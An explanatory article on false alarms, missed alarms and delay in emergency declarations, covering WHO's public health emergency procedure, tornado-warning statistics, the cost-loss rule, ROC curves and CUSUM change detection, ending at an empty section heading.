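# False alarms, missed alarms and delay in emergency declarations

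## What an emergency declaration does, and the ways it can go wrong

An emergency declaration is a formal finding that an emergency exists, by a person or body with the authority to make it. Governments declare states of emergency after floods and earthquakes, health ministries declare outbreaks, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declares public health emergencies of international concern. Under rules set in advance, the finding unlocks powers or money, or imposes new duties on people. Some recent laws and bills on artificial intelligence follow the same pattern. Whoever makes the finding can declare an emergency that does not exist, miss one that does, or declare too late, and people who remember the mistake may trust the next declaration less.

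A declaration changes what other people may or must do, whereas a warning gives people information and leaves the choice to them. When forecasters announce that a tornado is likely, for example, each household decides whether to go down to the cellar. Most declarations also serve as warnings, and some compel very little, but the distinction matters when assessing the harm from an error. Unlike a mistaken warning, a mistaken declaration can harm people who had no say, as well as those who chose to heed it.

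Suppose a football league agrees before the season that the referee will stop the match when a detector shows lightning within 15 miles. Lightning within that distance is the trigger, a condition set in advance that sets off an agreed response. The referee is the certifier, the person who decides whether the condition holds. A storm forecast that morning is a warning. The referee's whistle is a declaration, and the players must leave the pitch even if they think it is safe to stay. *Atypical Dermal Findings in a Patient Following a Lightning Strike Injury*, a medical case report, recommends that a lightning policy name a chain of command for weather decisions and set exact criteria for resuming play, such as no lightning within 15 miles for at least 30 minutes. Agreeing on the rules early helps people act consistently. According to *Physical Activity, Climate Change and Health*, referees,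 coaches and athletes can follow rules for interrupting and abandoning play in a storm only once someone has defined them. A referee who has to invent the rule late in a close match will have trouble persuading people that the decision was about the weather and not the score.

Triggers differ in how much judgement they leave to the certifier. A trigger set at fifteen miles leaves almost none, while WHO's, which includes the phrase "an extraordinary event", leaves a great deal.

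### Hits, false alarms, misses and lateness

On each occasion the certifier either declares an emergency or stays silent, and the emergency either occurs or does not. The four possible outcomes are a hit, a false alarm, a missed alarm and a correct silence. A classic set of counts of these outcomes comes from Sergeant John Finley, who in the 1880s forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) reprints his results.

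| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 (missed alarms) | 2,680 (correct silences) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, which is true. A critic replied that he would have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. When the event is rare, correct silences swamp everything else in the table, so the more useful measures each look at one row or one column:

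- The hit rate is the share of real emergencies for which someone raised an alarm. Finley's was 28 out of 51, or 55%. Forecasters also call it the probability of detection.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of all alarms that were false: 72 out of 100, or 72%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies in which someone raised an alarm anyway: 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%.

The last two have the same numerator and nearly the same name, and for the same forecaster one is almost thirty times the other. The difference comes from how rare tornadoes are. Write *p* for the share of occasions on which the event occurs, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate. Then

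false alarm ratio = *F*(1 − *p*) / [*F*(1 − *p*) + *Hp*].

In Finley's data *p* was 1.8%, and the formula gives a false alarm ratio of 72%. If tornadoes had struck on half of all occasions, the same *H* and *F* would have given a ratio under 5%. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that a certifier is careless, since it may only show that the emergency is rare.

Raising fewer alarms at random does not help either. Stephenson calculated what would have happened if Finley had withdrawn about half of his tornado forecasts by tossing a coin. False alarms fall from 72 to 37, and the false alarm rate drops by nearly half. But hits fall from 28 to 14, misses rise from 23 to 37, and the false alarm ratio stays about the same. To lower the ratio, a forecaster has to withdraw a larger share of the false alarms than of the hits.

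Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, gave the "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. A 2009 correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, acknowledged that this figure is a ratio. It also surveyed articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Any figure for false alarms needs its denominator checked before it is used to support an argument.

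Emergency declarations are also harder to score than Finley's forecasts. His 2,680 correct silences could be counted because he had to give an answer for every region twice a day. WHO has no such timetable, and nobody lists the occasions on which it rightly declared nothing, so its false alarm rate has no denominator. Critics can calculate its false alarm ratio, but only from a handful of cases. Clift (2020) noted in *Coronavirus* that WHO had by then declared only six international emergencies, so reclassifying one moves the ratio by 17 percentage points.

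A late declaration is a fifth outcome, which the table doesn't include. A declaration made after half the avoidable harm has happened still counts as a hit, because there was an emergency and somebody declared it. Counting any declaration after a set deadline as a miss works for tornadoes, because a warning is worthless once the funnel has passed. But epidemics last for months, and a late declaration may still save many people even though it comes too late for many others. For epidemics, the better measure is how much preventable harm happened before the declaration.

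### Justified at the time, or borne out by events

An alarm is false if the emergency doesn't arrive, even if the certifier was right to raise it. A declaration is justified if declaring was the better choice given the evidence and the stakes at the time. It is borne out if the emergency then arrives. For example, a referee who clears the pitch because lightning has struck ten miles away acts correctly even if the storm turns north, while one who clears it on a hunch under a blue sky is only lucky if lightning hits the pitch minutes later.

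Weather services openly accept this for some hazards. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page by the Australian weather and climate research group CAWCR, scores 72% of Finley's tornado forecasts as false alarms. But elsewhere in its guidance on scoring forecasts, CAWCR accepts that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at airports, may be justified when a miss is expensive.

The distinction can also become an excuse, since any certifier that raised a false alarm can claim that things looked bad at the time. Outsiders can test that claim only if the certifier recorded its evidence when it declared. WHO did this in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement that declared an emergency over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. It listed eight laboratory-confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, 246 suspected cases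 and 80 suspected deaths, and acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections. It also listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but a second test came back negative and WHO corrected the text. A reader can remove that case and ask whether the remaining evidence would still have been enough. It plainly would have been enough to show international spread, because Uganda had already confirmed two cases in travellers from across the border.

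False alarms are harder to count when the declaration itself changes the outcome. A tornado follows the same path whether or not anyone warns of it, so forecasters can compare their warnings directly with what happened. But a declaration can change the course of an epidemic. If it brings money, staff and vaccines that stop the outbreak, it will look like a false alarm afterwards, so a more effective response makes the certifier look less accurate. Suppose there are ten declarations, five over outbreaks that would have become disasters and five over outbreaks that would have died out anyway. The true false alarm ratio is 50%. If the response stops three of the five disasters, an observer sees two disasters and eight apparent false alarms, a ratio of 80%.

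A certifier could use the same reasoning to claim every quiet outcome as a success, so the claim needs separate evidence. The relevant questions are whether anyone did more because of the declaration, whether the outbreak was still growing when the response began, and whether it kept growing in places the response did not reach. If the answer to all three is no, the certifier probably deserves no credit for the outcome.

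### Detection delay and decision delay

The delay in declaring an emergency has two parts. Detection delay is the time from the start of the emergency until evidence of it reaches the declaring body, and decision delay is the time from then until the declaration. They have different causes, so a remedy for one may not shorten the other. More laboratories and better reporting reduce detection delay, while clearer rules or a certifier more willing to act reduce decision delay.

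*Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* shows both detection delay and decision delay. Of 67 outbreaks with a known response date, 29 had a long delay, about two weeks, between the first patient's symptoms and the response. Detection was hindered by poor official surveillance of a remote area in Papua New Guinea and by armed conflict in Somalia and Yemen. In Iraq, in 2008 and again in 2015, authorities held back a full response until a laboratory result allowed them to declare an outbreak. This was mostly decision delay, since they already had grounds for suspicion. The study measures time to the response, not to the declaration, so its figures also include the time it took to get people and supplies moving. The same limitation applies to *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, which covered outbreaks in WHO's African Region in 2024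 and found the delays especially marked between detection and the start of the response. With that caveat, the two studies suggest that much of the delay would remain if only detection were faster.

Time spent waiting for confirmation is hard to classify. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* notes that WHO generally needs a laboratory result and the consent of national authorities before it verifies an outbreak, and that either can delay an announcement. It is clearer to start the decision clock when the certifier first holds information that it could lawfully act on, and to count the wait for anything better as part of the decision, though one could call that wait slow detection because a suspicion is not yet evidence. For COVID-19, WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree, then met again on 30 January and advised a declaration,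 which followed that day. Counted this way, at least that week was decision delay, whether or not the wait was reasonable. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* repeats a much harsher verdict on the 2014 declaration, a "significant and unjustifiable delay".

### The public health emergency of international concern

WHO's power to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Member states rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and created the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. WHO has declared PHEICs for very different events, beginning with the H1N1 influenza of 2009, over which critics later accused it of overreacting. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk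 to other states through the international spread of disease and "potentially" requires a coordinated international response. The risk and the potential need for a response both concern what might happen, so an outbreak that later fades can still have met the definition in full. This makes it hard to establish that a PHEIC was a false alarm.

Article 12 of the Regulations sets out who decides. A state that finds an event on its territory which may amount to a PHEIC must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. If WHO's Director-General thinks a PHEIC is occurring, he or she consults the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee for its views on what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee advises on whether there is a PHEIC. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing roster of experts, and they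 should include at least one nominated by the affected state. That state may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. The committee only advises, while the Director-General makes the final determination and is the certifier in the full sense.

The Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026 was the first to come before a committee had met, as the Director-General told reporters three days later in remarks published by WHO (2026). WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out formal recommendations on 22 May. Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in making a determination, so its paragraphs are not fully consistent on whether that advice must come first.

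A PHEIC requires little of governments. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, but the Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless renewed. In May 2026 WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, but it had no power to stop them. A government that goes further than WHO's advice and significantly disrupts international traffic has to do little more than explain its health grounds to WHO.

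Most of the firm duties fall on WHO, which must work to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products. The declaration also lets WHO make the affected state's reports generally available to the other states bound by the Regulations, which the Regulations otherwise restrict. Other organisations have also tied commitments to the declaration. With *Day Zero* (2026), the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat used the Ebola PHEIC to start the count for the 100 Days Mission, an effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a threat. Beyond that, a PHEIC works as a signal, and because it compels so little, most of its effect depends on governments choosing to believe it. Clift describes its purpose as impressing on governments the need for urgent action and raising money for poorer countries and for research, and adds that public recognition of the term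 is extremely low.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". In 2020 WHO had declared a PHEIC over COVID-19 on 30 January and then called the disease a pandemic on 11 March, a word with no agreed definition and no legal effect under the Regulations. The new level gives it one. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions together:

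- it is spreading widely to and within multiple states;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

A "high risk" is enough to meet each of the first three criteria for a pandemic emergency, so the Director-General need not wait until hospitals are full. The procedure is the same as for a PHEIC. The Director-General judged that the 2026 Ebola outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

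The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. Eleven states rejected them, seven saying that their parliaments had to approve them first. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a state that has not accepted the category. During the negotiations, governments also turned down a proposed "early action alert", a formal step for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still call for WHO recommendations.

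## How likely an emergency must be before declaring it pays

The International Health Regulations define an emergency partly by what might happen, but they give no figure for how likely it has to be. A short calculation that forecasters call the cost-loss rule gives such a figure, using the cost of acting on an alarm and the loss that acting would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

In a town with a riverside market, traders must close and move their stock uphill when the council declares a flood emergency. This costs £5,000 in wages and lost sales, whether or not the river floods. If it floods while the market is open, the water destroys £100,000 of stock that the move would have saved. The cost of acting is *C*, the loss that acting prevents is *L*, and *p* is the probability of a flood in a particular week, given that week's evidence. This probability can differ from the base rate, which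 is the long-run share of weeks with a flood.

If the council declares, the town pays *C*. If the council stays silent, the town pays *L* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected cost is *pL*. Declaring is cheaper when *C* < *pL*, which is the same as

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio. For the market it is 5%, so the council should close the market even in a week when it is 90% sure the river will stay within its banks.

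*L* covers only the loss that acting prevents. If half the stock is too heavy to move, *L* falls to £50,000 and the threshold doubles to 10%. Under this rule, a catastrophe that nobody can prevent or reduce gives no reason to declare, however likely it is.

In another version of the rule, given by the meteorologist Harold Brooks (2020) in *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. In the market, a false alarm costs £5,000 more than a correct silence, and a miss costs £95,000 more than a hit. The threshold is therefore £5,000 divided by £100,000, which is again 5%.

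The rule also sets a limit on how often a sensible council can be wrong. Suppose its probabilities are accurate and it declares whenever *p* is above 5%. Of the declarations it makes at 6%, 94 in 100 will be false alarms. Over many declarations, its false alarm ratio will be one minus the average *p*, and since every *p* is above *C*/*L*,

false alarm ratio < 1 − *C*/*L*.

The market's alarms therefore break even when 95% of them are false. At that point the council raises 19 false alarms for every hit, and the 20 closures cost £100,000 and save £100,000 of stock. If a smaller share of the alarms are false, the town is better off than it would be with no alarms.

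A council that stays above the ceiling for years is wasting money, either because it overestimates the danger or because its threshold is too low. But staying below the ceiling doesn't prove that every declaration was worthwhile, since a few near-certain floods can raise the average enough to offset several closures the council shouldn't have ordered.

### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

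In practice the council sees evidence, such as the water level at an upstream gauge, and has to choose a threshold above which it will declare an emergency. Signal detection theory is the standard statistical way to analyze this kind of choice. It starts with two bell curves, one for gauge readings in weeks without a flood and one for weeks with a flood. Readings tend to be higher in flood weeks, but the curves overlap because a cloudburst can raise the water briefly and a flood can build from a modest reading. The share of the no-flood curve above the threshold is the false alarm rate, and the share of the flood curve above it is the hit rate.

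Raising the threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so the council raises fewer false alarms but misses more floods. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the council never declares, to the top right, where it always does. A useless gauge gives a straight diagonal between those corners. A better gauge moves the bell curves further apart and bends the line towards the top left corner, where the council catches every flood and raises no false alarms. The distance between the peaks of the bell curves, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime").

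Changing the threshold moves the council along its existing curve, reducing one type of error but increasing the other. To reduce both, the council needs better evidence, which gives it a new curve. If critics demand fewer false alarms without more missed emergencies, the council cannot satisfy them by setting a stricter threshold for the same gauge.

### When emergencies are rare

Suppose floods come in 1% of weeks and, at the council's current threshold, the gauge has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100 weeks, the council can expect one week with a flood and 99 without. That gives an average of 0.9 hits and 4.95 false alarms, so about 85% of its alarms will be false.

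The alarms are still well worth having. Over 100 weeks, the 5.85 closures cost about £29,000 and the 0.1 missed floods cost £10,000, a total of about £39,000. Without alarms the town would lose £100,000, so the system saves about £61,000. Closing the market every week would cost £500,000.

The council could save a little more with the same gauge. The table shows what happens as it raises the threshold, assuming the two bell curves have the same width. The second row shows the council's current threshold.

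| False alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Units saved per 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 91% | 41 |
| 5% | 90% | 85% | 61 |
| 2.1% | 82% | 72% | 67 |
| 1% | 73% | 58% | 64 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 19% | 41 |

The best threshold saves 67 units, and 72% of its alarms are false. The thresholds in the first and last rows save the same amount as each other, although 91% of alarms are false in the first row and 19% in the last. The council in the last row misses more than half of the floods, yet most people would trust it far more than the council in the first.

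At the current setting, the chance of a flood after an alarm is about 15% on average, three times the 5% that the rule requires. But when the reading only just passes the threshold, the chance is about 1.7%, so closing the market in those weeks loses money. The council should therefore raise its threshold somewhat, even though its false alarm ratio is well under the 95% ceiling.

The right threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose a second town has the same gauge and the same costs, but floods only once in 1,000 weeks. If it copies the first town's threshold, it will close the market about 51 times per 1,000 weeks and catch 0.9 floods on average. Closures and missed floods together will cost about 264 units, compared with 100 for doing nothing. A much stricter threshold would catch only 54% of floods but save about 40 units compared with doing nothing.

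Better evidence helps more than any change to the threshold. If the first town buys a gauge with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%, it misses fewer floods, raises fewer false alarms and saves about 80 units per 100 weeks, although about two-thirds of its alarms are still false.

### American tornado warnings, before and after 2012

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service appear to have moved their threshold around 2012, and the records are good enough to show the effect. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed every warning from 1986 to 2016, counting a hit only if the warning came before the tornado touched down. By that measure, the hit rate rose from about a quarter in the late 1980s to about two-thirds in the early 2000s.

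Some of the rise came from better evidence. In the early 1990s the Weather Service began installing a new network of Doppler radars, and Brooks and Correia found that forecasters then became better at telling tornadic storms from others. A chart in the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *NWS Tornado Warning History* shows detection improving and false alarms declining between 1986 and 2002. A 2025 estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Weather Radar* put the radars' total benefit, including their other uses, at $5.2 billion to $11.2 billion a year.

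Brooks argued in 2004 that in the late 1990s, by contrast, forecasters were mostly warning more readily on evidence of about the same quality, which raised the hit rate a good deal and the false alarm ratio slightly. In a published reply, Glahn (2005) questioned the number of non-events Brooks had assumed. As with WHO's declarations, nobody counts the times when no warning was given and none was needed, so any ROC curve for tornado warnings rests on an assumed number. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters seriously consider produces a tornado. They call this value arbitrary, but say that varying it changes the size of the results but not their direction.

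A series of tornadoes in the spring of 2011, including one that struck Joplin, Missouri, led to calls for fewer false alarms. The figures changed abruptly in 2012. The shares below are averages of the yearly figures in Brooks and Correia.

| | Before 2012 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning before touchdown | 66% (2008–2011) | 53% |
| Tornadoes with a warning only after touchdown | 9% (2008–2011) | 12% |
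| Tornadoes with no warning | 25% (2008–2011) | 35% |
| Average lead time, where the warning came first | 18.8 minutes (1986–2011) | 15.6 minutes |
| Default length of a warning | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |

The false alarm ratio, which had been near 75%, also fell. The signal detection model predicts that the hit rate will fall about twice as far as the false alarm ratio, and Brooks and Correia found the actual change consistent with that. A 13-point drop in the hit rate therefore implies a false alarm ratio of roughly 70% after 2012.

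Before 2012, every 100 tornadoes came with about 66 hits and 198 false alarms. Afterwards they came with about 53 hits and 124 false alarms. There were therefore roughly six fewer false alarms for each additional missed tornado, and the change was an improvement only if missing a tornado does less harm than six false alarms. Brooks points out that the record of any warning system implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anybody chose it. Brooks and Correia knew of no research that had estimated these harms, so the Weather Service had no calculation to show that the change was an improvement.

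The harm may have been smaller than the headline figures suggest. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes, and fewer than 1.5% of all tornadoes kill anyone, according to a government response printed in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). Lead times fell for both strong and weak tornadoes, but earlier research that Brooks and Correia cite suggests that longer lead times reduce deaths up to about 15 minutes, with little or no gain beyond that.

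The evidence that the threshold moved is strong but circumstantial. The later years had fewer big outbreaks, and forecasters do worse outside outbreaks, but that would have raised the false alarm ratio as well as the number of misses. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not faced the same pressure over false alarms, changed little or not at all in 2012. Some of the lost hits and lead time came from the shorter default warning length, because a warning that expires sooner catches fewer late-forming tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues, who evaluated the Weather Service for a government inspector general, could not determine the cause of the decline.

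Their evaluation has more recent figures, up to fiscal 2022. The Weather Service aims for a hit rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. It met the false alarm goal in 9 of 12 years, but had met neither of the other two goals since fiscal 2011. Raising the threshold for issuing warnings would produce this pattern.

The official measures also give late warnings more credit than the measures in the table do. The Weather Service divides each tornado into one-minute segments and averages the lead time over all of them, counting any segment without a warning as zero. Bewley and colleagues describe a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that was on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came seven minutes after touchdown, yet the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. Warnings for tornadoes in the top three of the six strength categories have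 met the lead-time goal since 2008, which the overall averages don't show.

Separate goals for missed alarms and false alarms can be impossible to meet together. Brooks recalls a question from the early 2000s about whether a hit rate of 80% with a false alarm ratio of 50% was a reasonable goal for tornado warnings. If one in ten of the storms considered produces a tornado, meeting that goal requires a *d*′ of about 2.2. Forecasters had a *d*′ between 1 and 1.35 in 2008–2011, so they could not have met it at any threshold. The imaginary river gauge has a *d*′ of 2.9, far higher than tornado forecasters have ever had.

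The evidence available to forecasters may improve. According to NSSL's *2025 in a Flash* (2026), a new system that predicts how storms will develop has given lead times of up to two hours, and the Weather Service began demonstrating it in 2025. But the agency has also lost hundreds of staff, and the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) describes the effects of recent staffing and funding changes as still unclear. Morris (2026), in *Tornado outbreaks catch forecasters by surprise after National Weather Service cuts*, reports that on the morning of 13 April 2026 forecasters saw almost no chance of tornadoes in east-central Kansas, where several struck that evening. This was a failure of a daily forecast, not of a warning, and a single case cannot show that the cuts caused it.

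### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose half the market's traders have stalls on high ground that never floods. They pay £2,500 towards every closure and gain nothing, so it is never in their interest for the council to declare. The traders by the river pay the other £2,500 and stand to save £100,000, so their threshold is 2.5%. The council's 5% threshold is right for the town as a whole, but too low for the traders on high ground and too high for those by the river. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by publishing the probability and letting people apply their own cost-loss ratios, but a declaration that binds everyone needs a single threshold. Even an ordinary tornado warning requires more of some people than of others. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) notes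 that official advice is to shelter in place, except for people in mobile homes and cars, who have to find shelter elsewhere.

The rule also needs a probability, and for new kinds of emergency there may be no good one. The Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* (2024), so forecasters can check how often a given radar pattern leads to a tornado. WHO has only a handful of past declarations to learn from. Experts may also disagree. If one adviser puts the chance of a flood at 1% and another at 20%, and the council trusts them equally, it can use the average of 10.5% and declare, because the expected loss rises in proportion to *p*. The rule is harder to apply when the council has no basis for weighting the estimates. It could then prepare for the worst case, an approach that decision theorists call maximin, but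 it would close the market every week whatever the gauge showed, because the worst case is a £5,000 closure if it declares and a £100,000 loss if it doesn't.

Finally, the rule assumes that one alarm has no effect on the next. If a false alarm makes traders slower to close next time, it costs more than £5,000 and the threshold should be higher. If that extra harm were worth another £5,000, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 9.5%. A missed flood can also damage the council's credibility, which lowers the threshold. The size of these effects has to be measured, and Trainor and colleagues describe the research on false alarms as mixed.

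## What waiting for better evidence costs

The council in the flood example makes one choice each week, on the evidence it has that week. A health authority watching for an epidemic faces the same choice again every morning. If it doesn't declare an emergency today, it can still declare one tomorrow with one more day of data. Waiting lowers the risk of a false alarm, but it gives an epidemic that has already begun another day to spread.

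Suppose a city tests its sewage for a virus every morning. The readings are scaled to average 0 on normal days, with a standard deviation of 1. During an outbreak they average 1, with the same spread. A single reading is weak evidence either way, since 16% of normal days and half of outbreak days give a reading of 1 or more. The *d*′ measure used for the river gauge is 1 here, about the same as for American tornado forecasters' evidence in 2008–2011. Combining several days of readings gives much stronger evidence, but the city then needs a rule for when to stop waiting.

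### Adding up the evidence

The theory of such rules starts with Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's test scores each observation by taking the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. For the sewage readings, the score is the reading minus 0.5. A reading of 1.9 scores 1.4, so it is about four times as likely in an outbreak as on a normal day. A reading of 0.1 scores −0.4, so it is only two-thirds as likely in an outbreak.

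The tester adds up the scores and stops when the total passes an upper limit, which means "outbreak", or a lower limit, which means "no outbreak". The limits depend on the risks of error that the tester will accept. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) states that no test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, if the observations are independent and follow a fixed distribution.

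The city can't use Wald's test unchanged, because the test ends once it concludes that there is no outbreak, and one could begin the next day. The city also can't keep adding each day's score to the same total indefinitely. Scores average −0.5 on normal days, so after 100 quiet days the total would be around −50. If an outbreak then began, with scores averaging +0.5, the total would take another 100 days just to return to zero.

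In 1954 E. S. Page, who was working on quality control in factories, proposed a simple remedy. As the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains, Page restarted Wald's test each time it came out negative, and set the lower limit at zero. The result is the cumulative sum algorithm, or CUSUM:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's score, or zero if that sum is negative.

The city raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*. In the run below, *b* is 4.6 and an outbreak begins on day 6.

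| Day | Reading | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 6 (outbreak begins) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 (alarm) |

The high reading on day 3 raised no alarm, and two ordinary days cancelled its effect. The alarm came on the eighth reading of the outbreak, although none of the eight was remarkable alone. With this threshold, false alarms come about 600 days apart on average, and the city needs just under ten readings on average to catch an outbreak. Before Page, factories used control charts that compared each measurement with a fixed limit and ignored earlier ones. To keep false alarms equally rare, such a chart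 would need a limit of about 2.9 and would take more than five weeks on average to catch the same outbreak.

### The price of fewer false alarms

If the city wants fewer false alarms, it has to raise *b* and accept a longer delay. For a good rule, when false alarms are rare,

expected delay ≈ ln(*γ*) / *D*,

where *γ* is the average time between false alarms and *D* is the information that each observation carries. *D* is the average score during an emergency, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its unit is the nat, which is what information comes out in when the logarithms are natural ones. The sewage readings carry 0.5 nats a day. (Writers on this subject call 1/*γ* the "false alarm rate", which is yet another meaning of that term.)

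The logarithm arises because the total tends to fall on normal days, so a chance climb to a high value is rare, and each extra unit of height makes it about 2.7 times rarer. Raising *b* by 2.3 therefore makes false alarms ten times rarer. In an outbreak the total climbs by 0.5 a day on average, so the extra 2.3 takes 4.6 more days. The city could have a false alarm every 6,000 days, or about 16 years, instead of every 600 days, but it would catch outbreaks after 14 days instead of just under ten.

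The formula predicts this difference better than it predicts the delay itself. For a false alarm every 600 days, it predicts a delay of about 13 days, roughly three too many. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a closely related rule in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), using readings like the city's. When they cut the probability of a false alarm from 0.56% to 0.056%, the average delay rose from 13.9 readings to 18.6, an increase of 4.7.

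A better rule would not remove the tradeoff between delay and false alarms. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, found the rule with the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm. In the standard version, the emergency has a fixed chance of starting each day. The watcher updates the probability that it has started and declares an emergency once that probability passes a set threshold.

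Often nobody knows the daily chance that an emergency will start. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged rules by their worst-case delay, which assumes the worst starting date and the most misleading earlier readings. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it achieves the shortest exactly. As with the river gauge, only better data can then reduce both false alarms and the worst-case delay.

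Better data can shorten the delay a great deal. For readings like these, the information in each one grows with the square of the rise in the average. A virus that lifts the average by two standard deviations gives 2 nats a day, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds a little over one day of delay. A rise of half a standard deviation gives only 0.125 nats a day, and the same improvement adds 18 days. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot an example with a rise of one-tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see by eye, which Shiryaev's rule took around 500 readings to detect. Information from independent sources adds up, so a second sewage plant with equally good readings would halve the extra delay needed to make false alarms rarer.

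### What happens during the extra days

How much a 4.6-day delay matters depends on how fast the threat grows. A threat that doubles every week becomes about 1.6 times as large in that time, while one that doubles every two days becomes 4.9 times as large. The table shows how much a threat grows during the extra delay needed to make false alarms ten times rarer.

| Information per day | Extra delay | Doubles every 30 days | Doubles every 7 days | Doubles every 2 days |
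|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 nats | 18.4 days | 1.5-fold | 6.2-fold | about 590-fold |
| 0.5 nats | 4.6 days | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 2 nats | 1.2 days | 1.03-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold |

In general, if the threat grows at a continuous rate *r* per day and evidence accumulates at *D* nats per day, making false alarms *k* times rarer multiplies the threat's size at the time of the alarm by *k* to the power *r*/*D*. When the two rates are equal, each tenfold cut in false alarms makes the threat ten times larger by the time of the alarm. At 0.5 nats per day, this happens when the threat doubles every 1.4 days.

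Suppose the city has one real outbreak every ten years, which does £10 million of harm if the alarm comes at the lower threshold, and each false alarm costs £1 million. The higher threshold avoids about 5.5 false alarms per decade, which saves £5.5 million. If harm is proportional to the size of the outbreak when the alarm is raised, the delay adds £1.1 million of harm for a virus that doubles monthly, £5.8 million for one that doubles weekly and £39 million for one that doubles every two days. The higher threshold is therefore clearly better for the slowest virus, roughly break-even for the weekly one and much worse for the fastest.

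This arithmetic makes two simplifications, one that understates the harm from delay and one that overstates it. First, it applies the growth to the average delay, but delays vary, and with exponential growth an unusually slow detection adds more harm than an unusually quick one prevents. *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes* (Gapeev and Shiryaev, 2013) studies the case where the penalty for delay is itself exponential. The best rule still raises the alarm when the weighted evidence first crosses a boundary. Second, the example holds the information at 0.5 nats a day, but a growing outbreak usually leaves more virus in the sewage, so later readings carry more information and the real delay is shorter. The 590-fold figure in particular is unrealistic, because an outbreak growing that fast would not stay hard to detect for 18 days.

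### When the response cannot be undone

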